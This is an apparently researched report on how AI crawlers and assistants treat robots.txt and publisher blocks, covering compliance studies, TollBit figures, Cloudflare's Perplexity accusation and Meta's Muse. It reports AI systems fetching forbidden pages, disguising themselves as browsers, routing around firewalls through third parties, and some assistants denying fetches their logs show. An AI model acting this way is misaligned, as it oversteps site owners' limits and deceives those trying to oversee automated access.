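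Publishers therefore have to decide which programs they need. Time allows about 70, including systems that keep its website running. Reuters allows a bot if it brings in a licence fee or traffic, performs a function the site depends on, or helps the site earn money, as advertising systems do. According to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, the crawlers in the Reuters file belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI.

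The publishers know that many crawlers ignore robots.txt, but they argue that refusal still creates friction, which brings AI companies to negotiate. Hardel describes the Reuters file as a way of saying "if you want this, let's have a conversation". Van Kirk wants to make scraping slower and more expensive by adding two seconds to each request and forcing scrapers to pay for home proxy networks, which route requests through household internet connections. A text file can do neither, so her argument applies only to publishers that also block crawlers at the server.

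Hardel says that friction has already worked for Reuters, which has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta. But Reuters is a global newswire, and AI companies might have wanted its reports anyway. Testing the claim would require comparing publishers that blocked crawlers with similar ones that stayed open to see which got better deals. None of these executives offers such a comparison.

Blocking is likely to help small publishers less. Search Engine Journal points out that an AI company can easily do without one local newspaper, and the newspaper may lose visibility without getting an offer. Small publishers would have more leverage if they acted together. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that no marketplace can form while they give their content away. He suggested that they all block AI bots together, even if only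 for 72 hours. He said a collusion lawsuit would be "a good problem to have" because it would mean they were still in business.

### What a publisher loses by blocking

The most direct risk of blocking AI crawlers is appearing less often in AI answers, as Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* warns. But BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* finds that news sites that block the relevant crawlers are still cited in ChatGPT and Google's AI products. PPC Land considers whether the AI companies got the articles from Common Crawl instead. That can't fully explain the citations, because about 70% of the sites also blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. Some crawlers may have ignored robots.txt.

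Zhao and Berman tried to measure how blocking AI crawlers affected a publisher's overall traffic. Using data from before May 2024, they compared publishers that had blocked the crawlers with publishers that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Some of that drop could have been the bots themselves disappearing from the statistics, so they also checked a panel of human web users and found a similar drop, though with more uncertainty.

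Their preferred explanation is that chatbots mentioned the publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems very fast for that to happen. Blocking GPTBot does not remove a publisher from a model that has already trained on its articles, and chatbots sent news sites little traffic at the time. Publishers also chose when to block, so another change in the same weeks may explain part of the fall. The estimate has also changed a good deal. PPC Land reports that an earlier version of the paper put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers. Reuters says its own traffic hasn't fallen since it adopted an allowlist, but its list allows the crawlers that send it readers.

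A publisher would lose far more traffic by blocking Googlebot than by blocking AI companies' crawlers. Google accounted for 91% of the referral traffic that Cloudflare counted in October 2026, while ChatGPT and Claude together accounted for less than 1%. But Googlebot also collects the pages that Google uses in AI Overviews, and blocking Google-Extended doesn't keep pages out of them. For two years, a publisher that wanted to opt out had to restrict its presence in ordinary search as well, which few would risk. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that nearly seven times as many customer websites actively block crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as block Googlebot.

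The two jobs became easier to separate in June 2026. Chan (2026) reported in *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping* that the UK's competition regulator had ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI features for British users. Google introduced its Search Console setting in response. But PPC Land notes that a site that opts out gets no traffic from those features. That loss grows as the summaries take up more of the results page. Publishers have complained to Digiday that Google is slow to provide the data they need to judge the effect.

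Cloudflare and many publishers want Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one without relying on Google to sort the pages after collecting them. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for publishers, says in Digiday's *Google’s forced AI opt out* that Google could do this "by tomorrow". He believes Google hasn't done so because the shared crawler gives it an advantage over OpenAI. Cloudflare and Raptive both have a stake in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and Raptive's clients depend on search traffic.

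### The case for staying open

CCBot, the crawler that publishers block most often in both surveys, belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives its archive away. Publishers that block it to keep their articles out of AI training also keep them from researchers who use the archive for other work. But publishers have a reason to block CCBot. According to PPC Land, an investigation in November 2025 found that Common Crawl had supplied AI developers with millions of paywalled articles despite publishers' objections.

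Allowlists can also shut out crawlers that have nothing to do with AI. A library, a university project or a new search engine can't pay Reuters a licence fee or send it many readers, so none fits easily into its four categories. Once shut out, they have less reason to obey robots.txt.

Blocking may also hurt readers, because chatbots answer questions about the news from the pages they can reach, and reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Publishers can fairly reply that reporting costs money, and that free access won't help readers for long if it puts reporters out of work. That justifies charging AI companies, but not blocking an archive that keeps old news pages for the public.

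A publisher could admit archives and researchers by adding their names to its allowlist, but someone would have to ask first. A researcher studying 10,000 news sites might have to ask each one separately.

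## How often do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

In controlled tests, crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon run under their own names have stayed out of websites that banned them completely. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, has ignored such bans. Programs that fetch pages when someone asks an assistant a question have a more mixed record. Researchers can't use server logs to reliably count bots that pose as ordinary browsers. Published figures for AI bots as a whole vary widely because researchers and companies count different bots, rules and kinds of violation.

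### A university tightens its rules

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied how bots responded when Duke University changed the rules on one of its busier websites. Staff replaced the site's robots.txt file every two weeks, making it stricter each time:

- The first file, which served as a baseline, closed only three minor paths.
- The second asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests.
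- The third restricted most bots to a single directory, /page-data/.
- The fourth banned most bots from the whole site.

At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's. The researchers also collected 40 days of logs from 36 of the university's websites and found 130 bots that identified themselves by name.

They scored each bot from 0% to 100%. For the delay, the score was the share of requests that came at least 30 seconds after the previous one. For the directory rule, it was the share of requests that went to /page-data/ or to robots.txt. For the full ban, which let bots fetch only robots.txt, it was the share of requests for that file. The table gives the averages for the main types of bot, weighted by traffic. Headless browsers are browsers that software runs without a window.

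| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One directory only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Crawlers for search-ranking tools | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average, including other types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. In 2010, Sun, Councill and Giles found instead that crawlers broke Crawl-delay rules more often than plain Disallow rules. Part of the difference comes from how compliance was scored. A bot that visits once an hour satisfies a 30-second delay without ever reading robots.txt, and Kim and colleagues note that many bots met the delay by default.

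Changes in bots' behaviour from the baseline are more informative. In the paper's statistical tests, the delay produced a significant improvement in six bots, while each of the two stricter files did so in twelve. The stricter rules therefore changed more bots' behaviour, even though more violations remained under them.

Some of the category averages describe only one or two bots. ChatGPT-User probably accounts for the whole "AI assistants" category, since its three scores are the same as the category's. AI search crawlers varied widely under the full ban, with Amazonbot scoring 100%, PerplexityBot 20% and Applebot 4%. The low score for search engines is doubtful because the average may include crawlers that the file exempted, which would count permitted visits as violations. The paper's results for individual bots give Yandex's crawler 36% under the full ban, although it appears to be one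 of the eight exempt crawlers.

The full-ban score can also understate the compliance of a crawler that follows the standard. RFC 9309 lets crawlers use a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours. Suppose a crawler requests 100 pages on the first day of the ban, using the previous day's copy, and then fetches only robots.txt, once a day, for the remaining 13 days. It has broken no rule, but it scores 12% because only 13 of its 113 requests were for robots.txt. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a crawler ignored the ban. A high score is stronger evidence that a crawler obeyed it. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User all reached 100%, a significant improvement on their baselines.

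GPTBot had scored only 31% under the directory rule, and ChatGPT-User 13%. The university tested each robots.txt file once, in a fixed order, so the difference could come from the rule or from a change OpenAI made between fortnights.

The researchers also found that AI search crawlers and AI assistants rarely checked robots.txt. They took logs from three other university sites with mild restrictions and divided them into periods ranging from 12 hours to a week. A bot passed if it requested robots.txt in every period after its first request for the file. Even with week-long periods, fewer than 40% of the bots in these two categories passed.

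As the paper describes this test, a bot that stayed away for a week would fail it, even though a bot that fetches no pages has no need to check the rules. This matters most for assistants, which visit only when a user's question calls for a page. Kim and colleagues also say they could not rule out that a bot gets the rules from a stored copy that another program fetched. Still, the finding suggests that a site owner's new rule may take more than a day to reach some bots.

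### Sites that banned AI crawlers from the start

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of outdated copies by building two new websites. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers with a single "*" group, and the other's banned AI crawlers individually by name. The researchers linked to the sites from pages they controlled, then watched which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

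Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, although the researchers had not asked ChatGPT to fetch anything at the time.

In November 2024, the built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt before fetching pages and obeyed it. The crawlers used by other developers' apps inside ChatGPT mostly did not. Researchers examined 5,000 popular apps and identified 23 separate crawlers behind the ones that could retrieve web pages. Only one of these crawlers read the file and obeyed it. Another tried to read it but had a bug, a third usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

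The test sites were small and new, with basic text and images, so a crawler gave up very little by leaving. More than half of the crawlers on the researchers' list, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the experiment couldn't show whether they obey robots.txt.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists to find out whether they knew about robots.txt and could use it. All of them shared their art online, and two-thirds considered themselves professionals. About 59% had never heard of the file. After a short explanation, 75% of this group said they were likely to use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

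Of the 38 artists who already knew about robots.txt and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over what the file contained, since many website builders write it for their customers.

Artists in general may be less interested in robots.txt than this sample was, because the researchers recruited through artists' networks and 83% of the respondents had already taken some action against AI. Most of those used Glaze, a tool for protecting artwork from AI that one of the paper's authors helped develop. A separate check of artists' websites suggests a large gap between intention and action. Squarespace, the most common host, has a single button that adds AI crawlers to robots.txt, but only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. Crawlers that obey robots.txt, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot, can still crawl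 a site that has no rule against them.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues warn that relying on robots.txt to prevent scraping is risky, while Liu and colleagues found that most large AI companies' crawlers respect it. Their results for individual crawlers differ much less than these conclusions suggest, at least when robots.txt bans a crawler from the whole site.

| Crawler | Kim and colleagues: one directory only | Kim and colleagues: full ban | Liu and colleagues: full ban |
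|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 31% | 100% | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | 100% | 100% | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | 100% | 100% | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | 13% | 100% | Obeyed when asked to visit |
| Applebot | 44% | 4% | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | 90% | 20% | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | 0% | 3% | Ignored the file |

The studies disagree most clearly about Applebot, and Apple's policy may explain why. The policy was that Applebot would follow a site's instructions for Googlebot unless the file named Applebot. Duke's file let Googlebot in and did not mention Applebot. If Apple still applied this policy in 2025, it allowed Applebot to continue, but under RFC 9309 Applebot should have followed the "*" group and stopped crawling. Liu and colleagues' files gave Applebot no such permission, because one contained only a "*" group and the other named Applebot.

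Most of the remaining difference comes from which bots each team studied. Kim and colleagues' averages include headless browsers, link-preview tools and software libraries for downloading pages, many of which scored close to zero under the full ban. Liu and colleagues covered only AI crawlers and reported on each separately. Their sites also kept the same rules throughout, so no crawler had to detect a change.

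### TollBit's rising figures

Both teams finished collecting data in March 2025. Later figures come mainly from TollBit, a company that monitors bots on publishers' websites and sells tools for blocking them or charging them for access. TollBit could sell more of these tools if publishers decide that robots.txt doesn't work. Its *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, is titled "The Bad Bots".

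TollBit (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 3.3% in late 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday, the share was 30% in the last quarter of 2025. PPC Land (2026) cites a European figure of about 15% from the 2026 report. These four figures don't all measure the same thing, so the apparent steep rise and subsequent fall may not reflect a real trend.

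| Period | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 3.3% | AI bot requests |
| April to June 2025 | 13.26% | AI bot requests |
| October to December 2025 | 30% | AI bot scrapes |
| January to June 2026, European sites | About 15% | AI page fetchers identified |

The last figure is a share of fetchers, not requests, so it can't show that bypassing has halved since 2025. A fetcher that makes one forbidden request could count as much as one that makes a million.

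The earlier figures may not form a consistent series either. A web page for TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), on the first quarter of 2025, refers to the "share of bots" ignoring the file, but also counts more than 26 million scrapes in March. The summary of TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) calls the mid-2025 number a share of visits, while the full report calls it a share of requests. Digiday describes the late-2025 scrapes as bypassing "explicit" permissions, which could mean that TollBit counted only rules that name a particular bot. These may all be loose descriptions of one measure, but the mid-2025 report doesn't define a bypass or specify which requests make up the total.

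The share of requests that bypass robots.txt can depend heavily on which requests the total includes. Suppose a fetcher that never reads robots.txt makes 1,000 requests to each of 100 sites. If 10 sites ban it, 10% of its requests are bypasses. If 30 sites ban it, the share rises to 30%, although the fetcher's behavior hasn't changed. If the total includes only requests to sites that ban it, the share is 100% in both cases.

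New bans probably explain only part of the increase TollBit reported. The company said changes to robots.txt files in mid-2025 were modest because most publishers had already named the best-known bots. The mix of sites on its network may also have changed.

A shift from training crawlers to fetchers also seems too small to explain the later increase. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports from TollBit's data that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while requests from fetchers, which retrieve pages for live answers, rose by around 33%. Suppose each kind made half of the requests at first, and fetchers bypassed robots.txt in 40% of their requests and training crawlers in 5%. The shift would raise the overall share of requests that bypassed the file from 22.5% to about 26%, far less than the increase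 from 13% to 30% that TollBit reported. Either bots bypassed robots.txt much more often, or TollBit changed what it was counting.

The European figures also depend on which bots site owners have heard of. PPC Land reports that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's YouBot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that a newer fetcher may have a low number of bypasses only because few sites have written a rule against it.

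### Twelve assistants and a forbidden page

ChatGPT had the highest bypass rate in TollBit's data for late 2025, at 42%, but it was one of only three assistants that obeyed robots.txt in a controlled test. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes the test, in which each of twelve assistants was given two pages on a small website. The pages were alike except that robots.txt allowed one and disallowed the other. Nothing linked to them, and each contained a secret reference number.

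The testers pasted each address into the assistant's chat window and asked for a summary and the number. If the assistant gave the right number, it must have obtained the page. The server log showed where the request came from and what name it used.

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page. Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi all did. Of these nine, only Mistral consistently used an honest name for its fetcher. Copilot's request came through Diffbot, a separate scraping company, and looked like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. For a single prompt, Grok sent requests from 17 IP addresses in several countries, all disguised as coming from a browser on a Mac. Site owners can't check compliance by asking the chatbot, because some assistants told the testers they couldn't open pages that, according to the log, they had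 already fetched.

The testers ran one round on one site, so an assistant that ignored robots.txt half the time would have had an even chance of passing. Meta's assistant failed this test but had obeyed Liu and colleagues' robots.txt file in November 2024, so its behaviour either changed or depends on the circumstances.

The gap between ChatGPT's result here and TollBit's 42% is harder to explain. The testers asked ChatGPT to read a page at a specific address. TollBit's publishers also receive visits to pages that ChatGPT found while answering a question, and ChatGPT may treat the two cases differently. OpenAI may also have changed its fetcher between the two measurements. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed a commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on 9 December 2025, but most of the quarter in which TollBit measured the 42% had passed by then.

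TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator, like OpenAI, says robots.txt may not apply to user-triggered visits. Leaving out these visits would probably lower its totals considerably, since ChatGPT had the highest bypass rate, but would not change the results for training crawlers such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider.

### What server logs miss

Some recorded violations come from impostors using another crawler's name. Kim and colleagues looked for them by checking which network each request came from. If more than 90% of the requests under one name came from a single network, they treated the rest as suspect. They flagged 18 names but few requests, including 33 of the 9,103 under Googlebot's name and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of Baidu's crawler. Most of the other names averaged fewer than five suspect requests.

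Impostors therefore account for little of the disobedience at Duke, although the university's security tools had already blocked some. Other sites may receive more impostors. An impostor also has little to gain from using the name of a crawler that the site bans. TollBit didn't say in its mid-2025 report whether it removed impostors before calculating its bypass rates.

Stored copies of pages can make an assistant look more obedient than it is. TollBit tested this in 2025 with a web page that displayed a new code every second. ChatGPT kept returning the same code for about 30 minutes, even to different users, and Gemini did so for about 15 minutes. Claude was still giving its first code when the test ended after 16 days. If the page's owner had banned Claude-User on the second day, the log would have shown no more visits and the ban would have seemed to work, even though Claude could still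 have been answering from its stored copy.

Neither problem casts much doubt on the finding that GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed full bans, since two teams observed this independently on different kinds of site. But the finding covers only what the crawlers did under their own names in 2024 and early 2025. An AI company can also get pages through a scraping service, as when Copilot visited through Diffbot, and those requests won't appear under the AI company's name. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of such services and says many don't obey robots.txt by default.

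Bots that never identify themselves are the hardest to measure. The Engelberg Center at New York University's law school surveyed institutions with online collections about surges of bot traffic. Respondents reported that some bots identified themselves clearly while others took steps to hide their source. Many respondents didn't notice the growth in traffic until it took their collections offline.

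A company can improve its crawler's measured compliance by disguising the requests that break the rules. Suppose its named crawler makes 1,000 requests and 200 of them break a site's rules, a violation rate of 20%. If the company moves those 200 requests to a program that poses as Chrome, the named crawler's violation rate falls to zero, but the site still receives all 1,000 requests. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of disguising its crawling this way when sites blocked its named crawlers.

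## What happened when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of stealth crawling?

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of stealth crawling, which is automated access that hides its operator, usually by posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied the same day that its assistant only fetched pages for people who had asked a question, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. Cloudflare's tests are good evidence that Perplexity could get pages from websites that had refused its named programs. It is much less certain how often Perplexity did so, because neither company published the records that would show this.

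### Websites that nobody else knew about

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues trace the case to complaints from Cloudflare's customers. These site owners had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules to refuse requests from both PerplexityBot, the company's search crawler, and Perplexity-User, its user-triggered fetcher. They could see the firewall blocking both programs, but they said Perplexity still had access to their content. Cloudflare checked the affected pages and confirmed that the blocks were working.

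Perplexity can answer questions about a page without fetching it if other websites carry the same facts. To rule this out, Cloudflare bought several new domain names and set up websites that no search engine had indexed and that outsiders had no way to discover. Each site's robots.txt file told all crawlers to stay out, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's two named programs. When Cloudflare asked about the sites, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their contents.

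According to Corral and colleagues, Perplexity first requested pages under its declared name. When the firewall blocked these requests, more arrived that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. They came from several networks and from IP addresses that Perplexity does not list as its own. Sometimes Perplexity did not request robots.txt.

Cloudflare then used machine learning and network signals to look for the same pattern elsewhere. It attributed 20 to 25 million declared requests a day to Perplexity, and another 3 to 6 million undeclared ones across tens of thousands of domains. On those figures, 11% to 23% of Perplexity's requests were undeclared. Cloudflare says its bot detection classed all the undeclared activity it observed as automated, but any requests that passed for a person's would be missing from that count.

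When Cloudflare also blocked the disguised requests, Perplexity drew on other sources and gave vaguer answers. This suggests that the earlier detail had come from those requests, which supports Cloudflare's account.

Cloudflare also ran the test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped because the site disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed the Disallow rule and showed the fetcher a block page instead, and it stopped again. No other program requested the pages afterwards in either case. This showed that an AI assistant could comply with both a robots.txt rule and a block page, and Corral and colleagues cited OpenAI as an example of good practice. Four months later, OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt for ChatGPT-User.

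Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots, the crawlers it trusts after checking their identity and conduct. It also added the disguised crawler's pattern to a ready-made rule that blocks AI crawlers, and offered the rule to all its customers, including those on free plans. About 20% of websites use Cloudflare, according to *Debating The Open Internet* (Harrison, 2025), an analysis for the investment firm Contrary. One company's judgement could therefore affect Perplexity's access to a large part of the web.

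### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) compares an AI assistant to a human assistant. A traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for them. Perplexity said that its assistant fetches a page only when a person's question calls for it, uses the content immediately, and neither stores it nor trains on it. The company also pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers put the user's request ahead of robots.txt.

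Perplexity argued that Cloudflare's reasoning would cast suspicion on every automated tool that serves a user, including email programs and web browsers. It said someone using AI to research a medical condition could lose access to valuable information because an infrastructure company disapproved of their software. Perplexity warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether such companies have approved their tools.

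Perplexity also disputed the numbers, saying that the 3 to 6 million undeclared requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for its customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for specialised tasks, and for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It accused Cloudflare of obscuring its methods, declining to answer questions and publishing a diagram that bore no resemblance to how Perplexity works. In its view, Cloudflare had either wanted publicity or made a basic mistake in analysing traffic.

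Perplexity's argument that it was acting for users fits Cloudflare's test quite well, since someone at Cloudflare asked a question and Perplexity fetched pages to answer it. If robots.txt doesn't cover such visits, Perplexity was free to ignore the file. But it already had a declared name for these visits, Perplexity-User, and the firewall had blocked requests under that name. A user's question doesn't explain why Perplexity would then return under a different identity. The comparison with Google has the same weakness, because Google publishes names for its fetchers and a site owner can block them at the server.

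Outside opinion was divided. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* objected that Perplexity had reframed Cloudflare's central claim without disputing it. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal thought Perplexity had made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

Perplexity's point about BrowserBase is a more serious challenge. Requests from BrowserBase's customers may look alike because they use the same service. A pattern learned from a few test sites could therefore match a lot of other people's traffic. If Perplexity's figure is right, Perplexity sent at most 45,000 of at least 3 million undeclared requests, or no more than 1.5%. Cloudflare's claim about tens of thousands of domains would then be badly wrong too.

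But a mix-up over BrowserBase can't explain how content from the test sites got into Perplexity's answers. Another BrowserBase customer might have stumbled on one of the sites, but that would not have given Perplexity its content. Perplexity did not explain in its reply how it got the content. If it hired BrowserBase to fetch the pages, the site owner would have the same complaint, because a contractor would have collected for Perplexity the pages that the firewall had just blocked it from fetching.

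Harrison also notes that Perplexity's story changed. The company first said the bot in Cloudflare's report "isn't even ours", then acknowledged it sometimes used BrowserBase. The two statements are compatible if Perplexity meant that BrowserBase ran the browser, but the first gave the impression that Perplexity had nothing to do with the bot.

### What outsiders could not check

Cloudflare published no logs and did not say how many sites it had built or how many questions it had asked. It described only in general terms how it linked the wider traffic to Perplexity. A full explanation would help bot operators avoid detection, so Cloudflare had a reason to be vague, but readers cannot verify its figure of 3 to 6 million. They cannot verify Perplexity's figure of 45,000 either, because BrowserBase's records of the requests it made for Perplexity are not public. Outsiders also cannot check Perplexity's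 promise that it doesn't store the pages.

Repeating the test now would not show what happened in August 2025, and Corral and colleagues expected the crawler's behaviour to change as soon as they published. In the test of twelve assistants described in the previous section, Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page. But that site relied on robots.txt alone, so the result doesn't show what Perplexity does when a firewall blocks it.

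Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the accusation. It sells tools for detecting and blocking bots, and recommends them in its report. A month earlier, it had announced that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid for content. It has since described plans for an AI Index, through which AI developers would get content from participating websites instead of repeatedly crawling the web. Publicity about a well-known company evading blocks helps promote these services. This interest does not make the test results wrong, and Cloudflare also had something to lose, since its customers, who included Perplexity, rely on it to identify bots correctly.

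The same facts lend some support to Perplexity's warning about gatekeepers. Cloudflare decides which bots count as trustworthy, sells tools for blocking the rest, and wants to run another way for bots to reach the content. A company that Cloudflare removes from its list of trusted bots has a fair claim to see the evidence.

### A similar complaint in 2024

Perplexity had faced a similar accusation before. Harrison recounts that Wired magazine accused the company of plagiarising its content in June 2024. That same month, a website owner who had blocked Perplexity in robots.txt found that its chatbot could still summarise his article. When he asked how, the chatbot said it could not ethically access a restricted page, then said it should not have provided the summary.

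The site owner's server logs are better evidence than the chatbot's answers. They indicated that Perplexity was using headless browsers without giving its own name or obeying robots.txt.

Harrison calls this behaviour identical to what Cloudflare described. The complaint came 14 months before Cloudflare's and from somebody outside the company, which makes it harder to dismiss the affair as a publicity stunt or a confusion over BrowserBase's traffic. But it concerned only one website, whose logs can't show how often Perplexity did the same thing elsewhere.

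Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024, accusing it of "content kleptocracy". That phrase refers to what they thought Perplexity was taking, while the website owner and Cloudflare also objected to how it accessed sites.

### Why hiding is worse than ignoring the file

A crawler can ignore robots.txt without hiding, as ByteDance's Bytespider did on Liu and colleagues' test sites. A site owner can still find Bytespider in the logs and block it at the firewall. They can also complain to ByteDance, publish a count of the violations or offer ByteDance a licence. These responses all depend on knowing who made the requests.

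A site owner can't block a crawler by name if it looks like an ordinary browser. The owner must either let it in or make all similar-looking visitors prove they are human. Such checks inconvenience readers and can stop welcome visitors. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's verification checks interrupted an AI shopping assistant from Meta, one of Walmart's partners. Walmart said it had not meant to stop the assistant. The property site Zillow acknowledges that its anti-scraping defences sometimes catch AI agents that it allows.

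Disguised crawlers are also hard to complain about, because a site owner first has to work out who sent the requests. The accused company can then reply that the traffic was somebody else's. Perplexity did so, and outsiders can't tell how much of this was true. Anonymous traffic also makes it harder for a wrongly accused company to clear its name.

Publishers also lose the bargaining power they hope to gain by blocking, because a company that can keep crawling in secret has no need to negotiate. Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab said in Digiday's *The coalition of the willing (and unable)* that some AI companies respond to a block by finding ways to "surreptitiously continue to crawl". Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, a publisher that uses blocking tools from TollBit and Cloudflare, said in Digiday's *Media Briefing* that a record of being bypassed would strengthen a claim if a court ruled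 in publishers' favour. Such a record is of little use, however, if it doesn't identify the company that bypassed the block.

On the other side, Harrison quotes a user of AI tools who thinks it is appropriate for a program to look like a browser when it fetches a page for a person. Many sites refuse any agent that identifies itself, so an assistant that gives its name may serve its user worse than a rival that doesn't, which is a real problem. A company can avoid it by hiding its assistant's identity, but that gives websites a reason to treat every unfamiliar browser as a possible bot, and companies that still identify themselves lose business to those that don't.

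### Meta's Muse

In 2026 the accusations turned to assistants designed to use a browser. Meta (2026) introduced Muse, which launched in the United States on 8 September, as a personal agent that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its users. Muse reaches some companies through connectors, which are direct links to their systems. On other websites it uses a browser that runs in the cloud.

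On launch day, Meta told users in an engineering post that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*. The launch announcement linked to the post but did not mention this itself. A month later, Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* found that Meta had published no user-agent name, header or signature by which a website could recognise Muse's browser. Meta does document a named fetcher, Meta-ExternalFetcher, and warns that it may bypass robots.txt, but site owners can still block it by name at the server.

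According to a GeekWire report quoted in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026), Amazon first complained that Meta had not told it Muse would access its store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to store customers' login details. Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and Amazon, which was already suing Perplexity over its shopping agent, began blocking Muse on 20 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had already said Muse could not see passwords, but did not respond when three news organisations asked about the block.

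Gruber accepts that a shop may refuse unauthorised software, but he asks how Muse differs from a human assistant, whom Amazon would serve without question. Scale is one difference. A human assistant shops for one employer or a few, whereas Meta runs the same agent for everyone who uses Muse. Users had downloaded it more than 6.6 million times within about a month. Amazon might reasonably want a policy on Meta as a business, but it can't apply one to visitors it can't recognise.

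Amazon has a financial reason to keep such agents out. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Amazon earned more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. But its demand that Muse identify itself is consistent with its own practice. Amazon's Buy for Me feature, which buys from other brands' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

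Muse reached the UK in November 2026. In Press Gazette's *Publishers need to fight back following launch of Muse and Dots*, David Buttle wrote that Muse sends much of its traffic through a headless browser instead of a declared crawler, so publishers without expensive technology can't tell that traffic from human readers. Buttle co-founded SPUR, a coalition that wants common standards for AI companies' use of publishers' content. Press Gazette is an associate member, according to its article *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*.

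Meta's own documents support Buttle's main claim, that Muse browses without declaring its name. He gives no measurements for "much of its outbound traffic", and the share will depend on how many websites Muse reaches through connectors. He is also right that detecting Muse takes special tools, though they may not all be expensive. Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic* says that Muse tries to pass for an ordinary visitor but that Fingerprint's product can recognise it, and offers a free account to start with. Fingerprint sells the product, so its success rate needs an independent test. Amazon, which has far more resources than most publishers, was blocking Muse less than two weeks after Muse's launch.

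Buttle tested OpenAI's rival assistant, Dots, by giving it one instruction to set up a daily briefing from the homepages of the BBC and the Telegraph, which both block OpenAI's fetchers. He doesn't say what name the requests carried, so his test shows that Dots got around the blocks but not that it hid its identity. Search Engine Journal quotes OpenAI telling users that if their cloud browser is blocked, they can ask Dots to try their own connected computer. In Cloudflare's 2025 test, ChatGPT had stopped when it was blocked.

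Press Gazette reports that SPUR then wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity, asking whether their assistants would respect publishers' controls. SPUR wants AI systems to identify themselves as automated and to name their operators. It also says companies should not use third parties to get around publishers' restrictions. That rule would cover Perplexity's use of BrowserBase if the pages came from sites that had refused Perplexity access. Press Gazette's article includes no response from Meta.

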